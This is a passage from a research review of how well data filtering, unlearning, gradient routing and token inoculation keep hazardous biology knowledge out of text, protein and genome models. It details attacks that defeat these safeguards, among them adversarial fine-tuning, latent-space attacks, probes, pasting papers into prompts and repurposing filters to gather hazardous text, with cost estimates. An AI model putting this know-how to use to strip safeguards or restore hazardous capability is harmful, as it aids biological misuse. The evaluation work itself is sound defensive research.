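| Provider adds the token | 80.4% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| No token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| User types the token | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |

A provider could give a vetted laboratory the full knowledge of the original model by adding the token to the start of each answer. Other users couldn't unlock that knowledge by typing the token into a question, because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of an answer. But without the token, the model also refused a quarter of the ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate many biologists.

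Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses hazardous questions more precisely if it contains the hazardous knowledge. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30 to 100 per cent and found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs). This fits Rathi and Radford's results, in which models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions but were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

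They also found a weakness in unlearning. After RMU, the model got 91 per cent of WMDP questions wrong when it had to write its own answers, yet at least one of three AI judges found practical hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its responses. The figure was 6.9 per cent for Token Inoculation and 45 per cent for the original model. The judges did not see the correct answers, so some of that detail may have been wrong and therefore useless to an attacker.

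Token Inoculation assumes that attackers can only send prompts to a model on the provider's computers. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who have the weights, because they could add the token just as the provider does. The method is therefore unsuitable for open-weight models, and it would barely hinder someone who stole a hosted model.

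## Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Someone who has a model's weights can train it on any text they like. Token Inoculation offers no protection against this, while filtering, routing and modular training are supposed to resist it, at least for a while. Researchers test how long with adversarial fine-tuning, in which they train their own models on text from the forget domain until the knowledge returns or the budget runs out.

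### Why ignorance should last longer than concealment

When a developer unlearns virology by fine-tuning, most of the facts stay in the weights, and the attacker only has to undo the small amount of training that keeps them out of the model's answers. That training usually suppresses many facts at once, so undoing it for a few tends to undo it for the rest. This is how Deeb and Roger recovered facts they hadn't included in their attack. If a model never learned virology, the attacker has to supply the facts.

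Suppose the forget domain consists of 1,000 unrelated facts and an attacker fine-tunes the model on text covering 50 of them. If the model has learned all 1,000 but generally suppresses them, this might be enough to restore them all, whereas a model that never learned any would gain only the 50. The difference is smaller in practice because facts in virology depend on one another, and a filtered model has still learned ordinary biology and usually some virology from documents the filter missed. It should therefore relearn the domain faster than a model starting from nothing, but more slowly than one that learned the material and only suppresses it.

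Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave the result this explanation predicts, since such text might expose concealed knowledge but can't supply missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as in their main attack. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method they used for comparison, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models got no better at the biology questions. So an attacker can undo circuit breaking without any virology text, and a company that adapts a model to its own documents might undo it by accident.

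The explanation applies much less to behaviour than to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took a model with 1.7 billion weights, which another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned it on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, repeated five times. It was only slightly harder to corrupt than an unfiltered model. They suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, which a filter can remove, whereas a willingness to be rude or to obey a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning virology but can't be relied on to make it refuse harmful requests.

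### Three hundred million tokens of biology papers

For their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps on the papers behind WMDP's biology questions, making two passes for a total of 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a LoRA adapter, and averaged the results.

The filtered models were still resistant to fine-tuning at the end of the run. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. They didn't define a score at which the knowledge would count as recovered, so the experiment doesn't show how much more fine-tuning full recovery would take.

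The attack was larger than any in the ten earlier papers they reviewed. It ran for 10,000 steps, more than three times as many as the longest earlier run. At 16 examples per step, it processed 160,000 examples. Multiplying the longest run by the largest batch in each earlier paper gives at most 64,000, so the attack processed at least 2.5 times as many examples as any earlier one.

Filtering held up less well than the other defences against latent-space attacks, in which the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a change to the model's activations that makes it answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues found such changes using 32 practice questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models when they could see the four options, but failed on the fill-in questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests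 but no biology, which seems likely given how many WMDP questions a model can answer from the options alone.

They also tried two ways to strengthen filtering. The first, adding circuit breaking, made the filtered models more resistant to the latent-space attack but improved their resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. The second was to teach the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors that were subtle enough to fool a non-expert in one version and obvious nonsense in the other, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training.

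Training on the falsehoods mostly didn't help. Fine-tuning raised these models' multiple-choice scores a little more slowly, but on other tests they often did better than models trained only on filtered data. Falsehoods can't teach true facts if they're written correctly, so O'Brien and colleagues think the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions. This is a reason to be careful with any defence that puts text about the forget domain back into training.

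### Routed and modular models

After removing biology from their Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each one on equal parts biology and other articles until its loss on biology fell to that of an ordinary model trained on everything. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps (85 million tokens). The strictly filtered model and the one trained with SGTM, their form of gradient routing, each needed 350 steps (92 million tokens).

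The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion). The filtered and routed models needed roughly two-thirds of that amount to catch up, so they were close to learning the subject from scratch, while the RMU model needed only about a tenth. Of all the relearning results, this one best fits the distinction between removal and suppression.

The 25 extra steps that SGTM needed could be a side effect of its poorer general ability, so they don't show that it removes more than filtering. SGTM kept a higher biology loss than the strict filter for the first 150 steps, then lost its lead. Its model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's general loss. Late in the attack, SGTM did no better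 than the matched checkpoint from the weak filter.

Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of data the attacker got, rather than the performance the attacker had to reach. In the main test of GRAM, their method with removable modules, the attacker got 512 sequences from each removed subject. This was about half a million tokens, or 1.3 per cent of what the original training data contained on the subject. The attacker could train on the sample up to 200 times, and they kept the best result. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, while the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt, the unlearning method.

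The table below gives exact figures for a smaller version of the test, on the models trained on children's stories. The attacker had 128 sequences per removed topic, at most 33,000 tokens, and 75 fine-tuning steps. A compute ratio of 1 means the model predicts the removed stories as well as an ordinary model does. The last column shows the share of the initial gap to 1 that the attack closed.

| Method | Compute ratio before | Compute ratio after | Share of the gap closed |
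|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA adapters, switched off | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The margins of error for MaxEnt are 0.05 to 0.06, so the 89 per cent figure is approximate, but the gap between MaxEnt and the rest is much too large to be noise.

GRAM's resistance also depends on how often the core learns from text on the sensitive subjects. The ratio after the attack was 0.78 when the core never learned from this text and 0.97 when it learned from every batch. In the second case, switching off the modules gave almost no protection. A developer who raises this setting to get a better model therefore gives up tamper resistance.

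### Medical text

Rathi and Radford, who filtered medicine out of their training data token by token, report that filtering was 10 times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi used the same procedure to test DETER, which trains the model against some of the removed text during pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that loss fastest.

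The next table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the knowledge took about 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model raised the number of tokens needed by only about 50,000. Token filtering did about 1.5 times as well as the combination of filtering and RMU, far below Rathi and Radford's factor of 10. However, developers normally apply unlearning to an unfiltered model, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to one that filtering had already made more resistant.

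The factor of 20 is real, but it compares small amounts of fine-tuning. DETER's 2.09 million tokens are 0.01 per cent of what the model saw in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi say that these budgets are small and that fine-tuning eventually overcame every method. DETER's lead also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08 per cent of pretraining, about 16 million tokens for the largest. At that point the token-filtered model was no better than the DETER model at predicting the answers to medical questions, even though it had reached the PubMed target with a ninth of the text. On those questions, DETER still resisted the attack better than document filtering.

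DETER complicates the idea that models resist fine-tuning because they lack the relevant knowledge. It starts from the same filtered data as document filtering, yet its model is much harder to teach medicine. DETER's extra steps may erase what the filtered model picked up from leftover medical text, or they may leave the weights in a state from which medicine is hard to learn, whatever the model knows. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation is right. The difference matters because an attacker might overcome a difficult starting point by changing the fine-tuning settings or doing a short period of general training first, whereas no choice of settings can supply a missing fact.

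### Why the results don't form a ranking

Side by side, the five sets of experiments look like this:

| Method under attack | Model size (weights) | Attack text | What counted as recovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering for biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens of WMDP papers, 10,000 steps | No fixed point; accuracy on WMDP questions | Still resistant at the end |
| SGTM | 254 million | Wikipedia biology, plus as much other text | An ordinary model's loss on Wikipedia biology | SGTM 92 million tokens, strict filter 92 million, weak filter 85 million, RMU 13 million |
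| GRAM | 800 million | About 0.5 million tokens per subject, up to 200 passes | No fixed point; lowest loss reached | About the same as filtering; MaxEnt mostly undone |
| Token filtering | Up to 1.8 billion | PubMed papers | Loss on PubMed papers | About 10 times as robust as unlearning |
| DETER | 1.03 billion | PubMed papers | An unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers | DETER 2.09 million tokens, document filtering 0.10 million |

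By token count alone, document filtering's resistance to fine-tuning is 85 million tokens or more in one experiment and 0.1 million in another. The two figures differ by a factor of about 900, far more than any two methods differ within the same experiment.

Much of that factor probably comes from how the target was set. Shilov and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia and measured recovery on Wikipedia, so the unfiltered model had already learned how its articles are written. Glarou and Jaggi trained theirs on educational web pages but measured recovery on PubMed papers. The attacked models were fine-tuned on PubMed, while the unfiltered model, whose loss was the target, was not. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred PubMed papers first learns their style, including standard headings, abbreviations and ways of reporting results, and this lowers its loss before it has learned much medicine.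 A filtered model can therefore pass the target while still knowing less medicine than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same papers and using its new loss as the target would remove this problem. Deeb and Roger did the equivalent by measuring recovery against the original model after the same attack.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided that bias by testing with questions, but their measure is biased in another way, because their attack used the same papers that the question writers worked from. Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of text, so their result shows how far that amount gets an attacker, but not how much text an attacker would need to reach a set level of performance.

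Methods can be compared soundly only within a single experiment, where every model is subjected to the same attack. In every experiment that compared filtering or routing with unlearning applied to an unfiltered model, the unlearned model lost its protection first. The size of the advantage varies too much with the set-up to be worth quoting on its own.

### Do larger models resist longer?

Roland and colleagues ran the GRAM attack on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that fine-tuning recovered less of the knowledge as the models grew. This may not be good news for developers of very large models, because the attacker had the same 512 sequences throughout, while the training data grew about a hundredfold.

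Each sensitive subject made up about 0.25 per cent of the training text, which was 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model and about 250 million for the largest. The attack used the equivalent of 22 per cent of that text for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest. The attack on the largest model was therefore about a hundred times smaller relative to the ordinary model's training text on the subject, and this alone could account for a good part of the trend. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the sample shrinks relative to the training data and say they would expect this result.

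A fixed budget isn't unreasonable, because an attacker's collection of papers doesn't grow when a developer trains a bigger model. But to learn whether size itself helps, one has to see how much text full recovery takes at each size. Glarou and Jaggi's results allow this, and for document filtering the answer is discouraging. The number of tokens fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, as the models became nine times as large. Larger models learn more from each token, and that works in the attacker's favour too. (The PubMed target may hide some real growth in resistance, for the reason given above.)

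DETER's resistance grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Its advantage over filtering rose more steeply, from 3 to 20 times, partly because filtering got weaker. Glarou and Jaggi also changed the strength of the suppression for the largest model, so the final increase can't be attributed to size alone. Their largest model had about a billion weights, and the results don't establish that the trend would continue in a model a hundred times larger.

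### What the computing costs

A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The model performs about two operations per weight to process a token, and about four more to work out the gradients. For the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models, rounding to 300 million tokens, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

O'Brien and colleagues' H100 chips averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during pretraining. At that speed, one chip would finish the attack in about six hours, but this estimate is low. They report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Short fine-tuning jobs often use chips less efficiently than a carefully tuned pretraining run. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, 34 chip-hours would cost about $100. Training one of the original models took around 15,600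 chip-hours.

The other attacks were even smaller. By the same rule and at the same speed, bringing biology back to the SGTM model takes about 8 minutes, including the harmless half of the text. The GRAM attack on the model with 800 million weights takes at most 15 minutes per subject. Undoing DETER at a billion weights takes 23 seconds, against about one second for document filtering. The true times are longer because small models wouldn't run at full speed, but a factor of 20 means little to an attacker when both times are this short.

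The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, 300 million tokens would take about 90 chip-hours at the same speed, or perhaps 500 if the attacker's chips ran as inefficiently as O'Brien and colleagues' did. Even 500 chip-hours is within reach of a determined individual. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say of their own result that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run thousands, and that the additional steps take very little compute.

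Larger attacks are therefore the obvious next test, but there is little evidence on them. Krishna Patel's funding proposal gives a figure of about 500 million tokens for restoring medical exam scores in a routed model, but not enough detail to check it. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models extensively, but O'Brien and colleagues note that its report omits the number of examples and steps. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a better attack than theirs could draw out more knowledge, and they released their own filtered models for others to study. Quirke and colleagues have since fine-tuned one, but on less text and for a different purpose.

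### Whether data is the real barrier

O'Brien and colleagues think that the need for good training text, rather than computing power, could become an attacker's main bottleneck. They point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that a suitable collection of text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Hazardous text should be harder to assemble than their harmless stand-in.

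The $200,000 is weak support for this. It paid for experts to write and check thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues used existing scientific papers as the text for their attack, and someone who knew which papers to look for could gather many of them for far less.

Their argument is stronger on the harder part, which is knowing which papers to look for. A novice who downloads everything that mentions a pathogen will probably get a poorer collection than a virologist would, and may not be able to tell that it is poorer.

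But the developer's own filter could help the novice, because a program that finds hazardous documents for deletion can also be used to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it removed, as a precaution. Anyone with a similar web corpus could still run such a filter and keep what it flags. Running both stages over the whole corpus took them about 2,900 chip-hours, or under $10,000 at the assumed price. The resulting collection would be large, though it would include a lot of harmless text.

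How much text an attacker needs is the least certain part of the argument. To recover fully, Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had seen. If that proportion held for a 10-trillion-token corpus that was 0.1 per cent hazardous, full recovery would take nearly 7 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on that much text would take roughly 2,000 chip-hours at full speed, which costs several thousand dollars. Finding 7 billion relevant tokens would be much harder than paying for the chips. These figures are only illustrative, because they extrapolate a long way from a result in a very small model.

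It also assumes that the attacker wants to recover knowledge of the whole subject. Researchers measure recovery across all of biology or medicine because they need an average over many questions. Someone trying to make one particular agent needs far less, possibly a few dozen documents, and no experiment described here tests filtering against an attack that narrow. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a hazardous dataset and the effect of training on it is still poorly understood.

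Having to find the right data is therefore probably a real barrier for a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but a low one for a group that includes a trained virologist. It is still an advantage over unlearning, where fine-tuning on a few related facts or even unrelated Wikipedia articles can be enough to restore what the developer tried to remove. An attacker who has found the few documents that matter may not need to fine-tune the model, because they can put the documents in the prompt instead.

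## Filtering in models of proteins and genomes

A biological sequence model is a language model trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Its tokens are the four letters of DNA or the twenty standard amino acids, and it learns by predicting tokens from the ones around them. To do this well, it must learn which changes living things tolerate. A mutation to which the model assigns a very low probability often damages the protein, so biologists can estimate a mutation's effect without an experiment. Some of these models can also write new sequences, and people worry that someone could use one to design a dangerous virus.

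### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on DNA from all kinds of life. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

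ESM3-open is a protein model. Its developers removed sequences unique to viruses from its training data, along with viral and non-viral sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List, an American control list. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call data filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for models of proteins and genomes in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so a classifier around the model would protect very little. Refusal training also makes little sense for a model that completes DNA sequences rather than answering questions. Filtering is much easier than it is for web pages, because sequence databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can therefore remove viral sequences by virus name and avoid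 most of the label noise that affects text filters.

The filter also removes knowledge that helps people design vaccines, so some developers deliberately include viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes one such model, which its developers judged low-risk partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents another, LucaVirus.

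### Training the same model with and without viruses

Nobody has released an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so it is hard to tell how much of Evo 2's weakness on viruses comes from the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, compares filtered and unfiltered models of another design, ESM-2. Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 50 million protein sequences. They trained each model on roughly 315 billion tokens.

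They made four filters of increasing breadth. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 per cent of the sequences), and the next removed those from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.26 per cent). A third removed every viral protein (0.88 per cent), and the broadest also removed close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms (4.77 per cent in total). They trained only three models with 3 billion weights, one for each of the two broadest filters and one without filtering.

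Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on three tasks:

- *Language modelling.* The program hides one amino acid at a time and measures the model's loss in predicting it.
- *Mutation effects.* The score of a mutation is ln *p*(new amino acid) − ln *p*(original amino acid), with that position hidden. The researchers compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.
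- *Long-range contacts.* A simple classifier reads the model's attention scores and predicts which amino acids touch in the folded protein, although they lie at least 24 places apart in the chain.

The table shows the effect of removing every viral protein.

| Model size (weights) | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
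| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

For mutations, only the changes at the two largest sizes are statistically significant. A rise of 0.173 in loss means the model gave the correct amino acid about 16 per cent less probability on average. Contact prediction for viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion weights. Loss on non-viral proteins moved by no more than 0.008 at any size, so the filter was selective.

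Filtering has a larger effect on bigger models because the unfiltered model improves faster with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. As with the text models that Roland and colleagues trained, the larger filtered model is still better than the smaller one at the subject removed from the training data.

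### Most of the loss comes from one virus family

The damage is concentrated in viruses that infect humans, but Maiwald and colleagues found much less of it in the pathogens on biosecurity control lists. In the model with 650 million weights, the loss rose by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on the lists, by 0.070 on the listed pathogens and by 0.008 on influenza A.

This is probably because filtering can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models were best by far at retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and this family accounts for about 77.5 per cent of the measured damage to language modelling at 3 billion weights. Six of the 31 sets of viral mutation data also come from retroviruses, and these six account for just over half of the total drop in correlation. For influenza's family, the correlation barely changed. ESM-2 is a fairly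 weak model of viral proteins, so filtering might reduce a stronger design's performance on the listed pathogens by more, but the study doesn't test one.

Filtering out a virus family mostly affected that family. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but at 650 million weights it raised the damage only from 0.102 to 0.161.

### Recovery for about 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues tried to undo the filter by fine-tuning the models on the viral proteins they had withheld, for up to 5,000 steps and 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. On average, models of every size recovered in both language modelling and mutation prediction, although their performance still lagged on a few sets of mutation data.

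The most expensive case was language modelling at 3 billion weights, which took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because this model was tested at only four points during fine-tuning.

The part that matters most costs less than $79 to recover. The $79 figure is for viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, on which performance was slowest to recover. At 650 million weights, recovery on this group took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, while performance on the unlisted human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first test, after no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about $2. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects at 3 billion weights took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23.

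The recovered model was also as useful as one that had never been filtered. When the researchers trained both further on laboratory measurements of mutations, their average correlations on new viral data were within 0.001 of each other. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

### BioRiskEval

A year earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had attacked the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. Their test suite, BioRiskEval, tests a model's knowledge of viruses by measuring how well it predicts viral genomes, how well it ranks the effects of mutations in 16 laboratory datasets, and how well its activations predict the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

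Fine-tuning worked quickly when the test virus had close relatives in the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues held out one species and trained on the rest of its genus (a group of closely related species). Within 50 steps, or 0.72 chip-hours, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning was much less effective when they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps cut perplexity by about 20 per cent, and in the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

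Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps (28.9 chip-hours) raised the correlation for mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. This approached the score of the original ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins.

Black and colleagues found a weaker recovery when they fine-tuned the same model on much less data, 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. Median perplexity on 12 other such genomes fell from 3.83 to 3.55, where random guessing among four letters gives 4. A control model fine-tuned on bacterial viruses reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. The model fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses gained some ability to pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.59 on a scale where chance is 0.5. EVEscape, an existing specialised tool, scored 0.8.

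### What the probes found

Wei and colleagues also tried to extract knowledge from Evo 2 without changing the model. They trained linear probes on its activations, using 5,600 laboratory measurements of viral mutations. On about 148,500 other mutations, the best probe had a correlation of 0.159, nearly as high as with fine-tuning. For virulence, a probe trained on 37 influenza strains reached a correlation of 0.46 on the other 332.

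Wei and colleagues conclude that the model probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. The probes certainly found something useful in the model's activations, because the same method did much worse with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a text model. But some of a probe's skill comes from the viral data it trains on, and the virulence probe may also be relying on similarities between new strains and those in its training data. Wei and colleagues reasonably argue that generalising to new strains is itself the danger, but this doesn't show that the filter missed anything.

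An unfiltered Evo 2 would help to settle this, because probes on it could be compared with probes on the filtered version. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their contact test, where the classifier learned only from non-viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, so filtering had degraded their internal representations as well as their predictions, though some information remained. Many mutations harm a viral protein for the same physical reasons that they would harm any other protein, and a model can learn those reasons from the proteins of bacteria or mice. In line with this, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability.

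The absolute scores are modest too. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in virulence. Wei and colleagues say the model's capabilities remain limited and can't readily be exploited for malicious purposes.

### Why filtering looks less durable here

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered text models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the protein models recovered within 5,000. Much of this contrast may come from how the researchers measured it. The attack on the text models used about 300 million tokens. The largest protein model needed between 790 million and 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully on its slowest group of viruses, so if Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 300 million, they would have reported that it was still resisting. The two attacks cost similar amounts of money, with one full run of the text attack estimated at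 about $50.

The protein models did recover faster at predicting mutation effects, needing about 260 to 390 million tokens at the largest size. But predicting mutation effects is a ranking task, and O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, so it isn't clear that the two recoveries are comparable. Maiwald and colleagues also set a lenient target. They compared a filtered model fine-tuned on viruses with an unfiltered model that had no extra training, and the fine-tuned models did slightly better on contact prediction. Nobody has applied the same attack and the same definition of recovery to both kinds of model.

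Model size is the best-supported explanation, since the compute needed for recovery rose from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs in the two smallest protein models to at least 14 in the largest. Part of that rise is because larger models use more compute per token. A model with 3 billion weights uses 4.1 times as much per token as one with 650 million, which could by itself explain the increase between those two sizes. Up to 650 million weights, the number of tokens needed clearly grew as well. Every protein model had the same pretraining budget, so the share of it needed for recovery also grew. Maiwald and colleagues note that this is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in text models, so size probably doesn't have the same effect in every kind of model.

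Biology has general rules, which may also help filtered models recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that training the largest filtered model on laboratory data from non-viral proteins narrowed its gap on viral mutations from 0.116 to 0.091, though most of the gap remained. Fine-tuning filtered text models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, by contrast, did not help them.

Filtering is a weaker safeguard in practice for protein and genome models because most viral sequences are in public databases, sorted by species, whereas someone attacking a text model has to work out which papers matter. This can't explain the difference between the experiments, because the researchers in both already had the data they needed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of protein and genome models without blocking it, and warns that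 language models can help people remove the safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as the models. They found that a model's skill with one virus family depends on data from that family, which is encouraging for this idea. But the BioRiskEval results imply that withholding one species' sequences would achieve little if those of its close relatives stayed public. Neither study tested an attacker who had to find the sequences first, and controls on new data would not affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

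## Supplying or inferring the missing knowledge without retraining

Language models can use information in the prompt that never appeared in their training data, an ability called in-context learning. Filtering, gradient routing and modular training all leave this ability intact, so an attacker who pastes a scientific paper into a filtered model's prompt might get the help that filtering was meant to prevent.

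### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 1,000 abstracts from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. An expert had to be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert had to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models saw only the question and the options in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

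The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap may remain because a model does best when it can combine the supplied text with knowledge from training.

The test favors the attacker because, like a perfect search engine, it supplies the right document and nothing else. A non-expert could also answer the questions by reading the abstract, without any AI. The result therefore shows that filtered models can still read about the forget domain, but not that they could help someone who doesn't understand the paper. Questions that required both the paper and a good understanding of virology would be more informative, and a filtered model might do considerably worse on them.

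### Adding circuit breaking to filtering

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, whether that text comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, which made them less likely to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answers. Circuit breaking also protected better than filtering alone against a milder attack, in which the prompt contained 16 other questions with their answers.

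Filtered models resist fine-tuning but can use supplied text, while circuit breaking blocks the use of supplied text but doesn't survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined the two attacks, fine-tuning each model and then giving it the open-book test. None of the defences withstood this, including filtering and circuit breaking used together.

The separate results make this unsurprising. In the combined attack, the abstract supplies the biological facts, so fine-tuning only has to undo the circuit breaking, which training on ordinary Wikipedia articles can do. Against an attacker who has the right documents, the combined defence probably lasts only about as long as the circuit breaking.

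Circuit breaking also hinders legitimate work, which this test doesn't measure. A model that can't make sense of a virology abstract can't summarise it for a vaccine researcher. All the abstracts came from the forget domain, so the scores also don't measure how far the disruption spreads into neighbouring subjects.

### Why perfect removal would not be enough

The general argument is older than these experiments. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, pointed out that a prompt can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned or never had. Write *M* for the original model, *M̂* for the model after unlearning, and *x* for a request about the removed subject. With a suitable prompt,

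*M*(*x*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *x*)

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. To stop the model from reasoning about tigers, the developer removes the concept perfectly. But if a user writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would then no longer understand zebras.

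Better unlearning can't solve this problem, because even a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the removed knowledge can still learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and an attacker could split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless individually. Refusals could also help an attacker by revealing which recipes are dangerous.

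*UnUnlearning* is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives little detail on how much the attacker must put in the prompt. To restore the model's knowledge of tigers, the user had to know that a tiger is a big striped cat. If an attacker has to supply all the missing knowledge, the model adds little. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably provides little extra help.

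I find this reply only partly convincing. A novice who has the right paper may not understand it, and a model could explain it, connect it to other papers and find mistakes in the novice's plan. But the novice first has to find the right paper, and a model with no knowledge of virology is little help with that. As with fine-tuning, isolation should hinder novices far more than trained virologists, and novices are also the people a model with that knowledge would help most.

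### Agents with search tools

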